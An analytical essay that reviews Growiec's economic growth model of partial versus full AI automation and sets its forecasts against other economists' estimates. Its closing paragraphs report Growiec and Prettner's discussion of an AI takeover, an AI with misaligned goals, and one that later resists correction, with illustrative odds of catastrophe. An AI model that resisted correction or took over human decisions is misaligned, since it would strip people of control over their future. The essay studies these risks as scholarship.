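If an AI wave is coming, it should appear in investment before productivity. Software investment grew by 11.1 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than any other kind, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis described by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site. The Bureau treats software investment as a proxy for AI adoption, though firms buy software for many other reasons.

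The growth of the capital stock shows less sign of a break. Software of all kinds added about 0.8 percentage points to that growth in both 2019 and 2024, while the contribution of computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 0.5 points to 0.3. These detailed figures stop just before the surge in data-centre building in 2025.

That surge raised demand a great deal but GDP by less, because the United States imports much of the equipment. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $40 million, whether or not the data centre ever replaces any human thinking. A larger and more lasting effect can come later, if the data centre sells services or helps other firms produce more. The chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. At the depreciation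 rate that Growiec and colleagues use for computers, they lose two-thirds of their value in three years, so a growing part of the spending must go towards replacing them.

Adding 2025 and 2026 to the accounts would not be enough to test the interlude hypothesis. Under the current rules, data-centre buildings would count as physical capital, while AI chips would count as computer equipment, and so largely as digital software if their users had mostly cognitive jobs. A boom in compute would then look like a boom in software, even though growth in the theory depends heavily on which of the two is scarce.

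## The growth model and its forecasts for the world economy

Growiec derives his forecasts from a model of how output, knowledge and capital grow together, not from the American data. The results depend mostly on whether some essential task always remains for people to do.

### Why one human task can hold back the rest

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) models a task with two necessary steps. Doing more of one step is a poor replacement for doing too little of the other. People and programmable machines can replace each other within each step, except that under partial automation only people can do the second. Under full automation, machines can do both steps.

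For example, suppose there is one worker, and a unit of machine work achieves as much as he does. Let output be 2T₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of work that go into each step and the elasticity of substitution between the steps is one half. At first the worker divides his time between the steps. Machine work in the first step frees him for the second, so he and the machines are perfect substitutes. Once there is one unit of machine work, he spends all his time on the second step. What happens after that depends on whether machines can follow him there:

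| Machine work | Output, partial automation | Worker's share of income | Output, full automation | Worker's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 5 | 10% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 50 | 1% |

Under partial automation, output can never exceed 2, however many machines there are, because one person does the whole second step. People and machines have become complements. Under full automation, machines work on both steps, which grow together, and people and machines are substitutes. If machines are worse at the second step than at the first, Growiec finds an interval in which people and machines specialize and are complements. The interval ends when machine work is plentiful enough to be worth using in the second step too.

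The worker's pay, his share multiplied by output, rises from 0.5 towards 2 under partial automation. Under full automation it stays at 0.5, but only because the example treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within each step. If they are imperfect substitutes, pay rises, but more slowly than output.

In both cases the worker's share first falls from 100 to 50 per cent. We therefore can't tell from a falling labour share, such as the American one, which kind of automation an economy is heading for.

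Economists often reply that new tasks will appear for people to do, an argument Growiec finds in the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. He answers that it assumes machines cannot do the new tasks, at least at first. If they can, new tasks create no extra demand for people. His logic is sound, but his example of full automation is weaker. He contrasts Kodak, which employed 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which started with fifteen. Instagram's users take the photographs themselves and other companies make their phones, so its small staff doesn't show that machines do the whole task.

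### Output, ideas and capital

Growiec extended this distinction to the whole economy in *What Will Drive Global Economic Growth in the Digital Age?* (2023). His model has a production sector and a research sector, and Growiec restates it in his 2025 slides as three equations:

Output: Y = F(G₁(ζN, K), G₂(AhN, AψχK))

Ideas: Ȧ = A^φ · Φ(G₁(ζN, K), G₂(AhN, AψχK))

Capital: K̇ = sY − δK

A dot over a variable means its change per year. G₁ combines people and machines within hardware, and G₂ combines them within software. F turns the results into goods, while Φ turns them into new knowledge. In the third equation, society saves and invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year.

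The exponent φ measures research spillovers, or how much existing knowledge speeds up discovery beyond making researchers and their software more productive. A value of zero means there are none. Growiec holds population constant and assumes that skills, the quality of digital software, the saving rate and the share of compute in capital all eventually level off.

Under full automation, the growth rate follows in three steps:

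1. As capital accumulates, machines do nearly all the physical work, so hardware is roughly αK. (This α is a constant that converts capital into hardware, not the weight in the American accounts.) Software is roughly proportional to AψχK. Dividing one by the other cancels K, so software per unit of hardware rises with knowledge, without limit.
2. Hardware and software are gross complements, so even unlimited software can raise output per unit of hardware only to a ceiling, a. Output therefore approaches αaK and is proportional to capital.
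3. Putting this into the capital equation gives K̇ = sαaK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate, g = sαa − δ.

Output, capital and compute then all grow at the rate g. Knowledge has already made software abundant, and further growth comes from building more machines.

Under partial automation, growth still depends on new knowledge. If research uses machines, capital and knowledge can sustain each other's growth. Growiec calls this a dual growth engine.

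He finds that full automation of either production or research is enough for growth at the rate g. If AI automates only research, people remain essential in production, but knowledge can grow fast enough to make their work abundant relative to machines. As written, the equations give this result only if spillovers are positive (φ > 0). If φ is zero, knowledge grows only in step with capital, and growth settles at a lower rate.

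In the slides, when research uses machines and φ is above zero, the same formula also applies under partial automation and even with no automation. AI would then be unnecessary for the long-run growth rate that Growiec associates with it. Growiec and colleagues avoid this result in the 2024 paper by letting spillovers act only through software, so research also runs short of hardware and knowledge cannot outgrow capital.

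### Four scenarios and their conditions

The 2024 paper also numbers spillovers differently, with 1 for none. The table uses the 2023 convention throughout.

| Scenario | Automation | Other conditions | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular stagnation | partial | 2023: research without machines, φ below 1; 2024: negative spillovers | ever slower, but never zero |
| Balanced growth | partial | 2023: research with machines, φ = 0; 2024: zero or positive spillovers | 2–3% a year, or slightly more |
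| Accelerated growth | full | no endless improvement in hardware | 20–30% a year |
| Technological singularity | full | 2023: endless improvement in hardware; 2024: a new, far more productive kind of programmable hardware | 2023: explosive; 2024: perhaps another tenfold acceleration or more |

The 2023 version of the condition for stagnation required research to be done without machines, and hardly any modern laboratory works that way. The 2024 version is easier to meet because it requires only that discoveries make further discoveries harder. Growiec and colleagues still call the scenario highly restrictive, although they acknowledge that economists dispute the size of research spillovers.

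Growiec has also become more confident about full automation. In 2023 he presented partial and full automation as two likely scenarios. A year later he and his colleagues made full automation their baseline, citing philosophical and economic arguments and a belief they describe as widely shared among AI experts. The type of automation is an assumption in the model, so the equations provide no support for the change. Growiec and his colleagues give no date for full automation. In his slides he lists other people's forecasts for human-level AI or a singularity, which range from 2027 to about 2050, but doesn't add his own.

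Growiec argues against a singularity because thermodynamics limits energy efficiency. Without that limit, compute could stop being scarce, and growth would reinforce itself and keep accelerating. The limit applies to computing too, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy it requires, even though the energy computers need for a given amount of work has halved about every year and a half for sixty years.

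This argument rules out endless acceleration but not one more jump to a better kind of machine, which is how the 2024 paper defines the singularity. It also counts against the accelerated scenario in the very long run. Hardware growing at 25 per cent a year would multiply about 70,000 times in fifty years. Once efficiency reached its limit, energy use would have to grow as fast as hardware. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first posted in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume that investment will keep energy from limiting growth. That assumption may hold for some decades but not forever.

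### Where the 20–30 per cent comes from

Growiec and colleagues take the 20–30 per cent from their figure for the past growth of compute rather than calculating it from their model. Growiec and Prettner say they are referring to general-purpose compute and robots, not the faster-growing compute used to train leading AI models.

In the model, however, causation runs the other way. Once compute's share of capital has levelled off, compute can grow only as fast as saving and investment allow, and the capital equation doesn't account for machines getting cheaper. Output and compute could therefore grow at the same rate because compute had slowed down.

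The model can produce a growth rate if we supply numbers for the formula. The following calculation is an illustration, not one of Growiec's forecasts. It assumes that society saves 25 per cent of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that yearly output starts at one third of the capital stock. Capital then initially grows by 3.3 per cent a year. The weights are those of the 2024 paper, 0.44 on hardware and 0.55 on capital within hardware. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software, output per unit of capital approaches

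αa = ⅓ × 0.55 × 0.44^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so αa is 0.42 and growth is 0.25 × 0.42 − 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

| Elasticity σ | Largest possible rise in output with existing hardware | Long-run output per unit of capital | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 0.42 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 times | 0.63 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 6.8 times | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.83 | 61 times | 11 | 273% |

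Growth of 20–30 per cent requires an elasticity between about 0.67 and 0.71. Growiec and colleagues chose 0.83 for the United States, which gives an implausible growth rate. It would also mean that perfect instructions could raise output 61-fold with existing machines and physical labour. A function that fits fifty years of modest change can be badly wrong when software becomes practically unlimited.

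At an elasticity of 0.5, society would have to save 60 per cent of its output to reach 20 per cent growth. Full automation removes the human limit on growth, but the resulting growth rate depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured well. The model therefore gives much stronger support to a forecast of faster growth than to any particular rate.

Other economists have also argued that growth could accelerate tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules this out. They call such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, which is a weaker claim than treating it as the baseline.

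### How soon growth could accelerate

Most near-term forecasts are far lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5 per cent a year.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are more optimistic and suggest growth of 4–5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in that period, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They expect AI to affect GDP with long and variable lags. They are arguing against predictions by people in the AI industry, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, not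 against Growiec.

Growiec could accept Moll and Imas's forecast, because his own growth rate is a long-run one without a date and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. But his model is little help in predicting lags, because it assumes that digital software immediately spreads to all available compute. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out legal and economic obstacles to its spread. So Moll and Imas have the better argument about the next fifteen years, since firms need time to reorganize even when the software is ready.

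Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model the years to 2030 in more detail. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Korinek and colleagues compare this scenario with several other models of rapid growth but do not present it as a test of Growiec's model. They assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, leave out advances in robotics and do not separate compute from other capital.

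Their 15 per cent need not contradict Growiec, even though people still do more than half of cognitive work, because partial automation can produce a burst of growth before the work left to people limits it. In the two-step example, going from one unit of machine work to a vast number at most doubles output. If that doubling took five years, growth would average about 15 per cent a year and then fade. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a larger effect in another model, where growth can pass 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks. A few years of very fast growth would therefore not show that Growiec's long-run regime had begun.

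The Anthropic paper is a stronger challenge to his claim that automating research is enough. Even in its extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under one per cent by 2030, because physical tasks remain a bottleneck. Korinek and colleagues treat this estimate as a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Growiec can reply that his research sector also needs hardware, which robots could supply, and that his result concerns the long run. Full automation of research would then include laboratory work. AI agents that finish many coding or analysis tasks would not achieve it if people still had to run the experiments or choose which results to pursue.

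### Human decisions as the last bottleneck

Jones (2026) centres his argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* on that difficulty. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like this decision weak links. He thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of them.

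This is close to Growiec's own account of partial automation, although Jones does not frame his essay as a response to it. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Growiec works out what happens after the last essential human task is automated, while Jones stresses how long that may take. Growiec's model gives no reason to expect it sooner, because it doesn't explain when machines will become able to do a task or when people will let them.

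Growiec and Prettner do offer an argument about the second part. They count high-level decisions in business, politics and the military among the essential tasks, so people who insisted on making those decisions would hold back the whole economy. They expect competition to weaken that resistance. A firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and armies face the same pressure. The argument is plausible for firms in a fast-moving market but weaker where the law requires a responsible person, because all competitors then face the same delay.

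This makes their condition for explosive growth stricter than in the 2024 paper. AI that could do every task would raise growth somewhat, but a growth explosion would require people to hand decisions over to AI too, which Growiec and Prettner call an AI takeover. People would then benefit only if the AI's goals were aligned with human flourishing and remained open to correction. Otherwise, output could grow rapidly while humanity lost control of it or died out.

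Growiec and Prettner do not estimate how likely this is, but one of their illustrations gives even odds to each of four events: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if its goals are right at first, it later resists correction. Those odds imply a 25 per cent chance of a takeover, which consists of about a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe and about a 6 per cent chance of explosive growth that benefits people.
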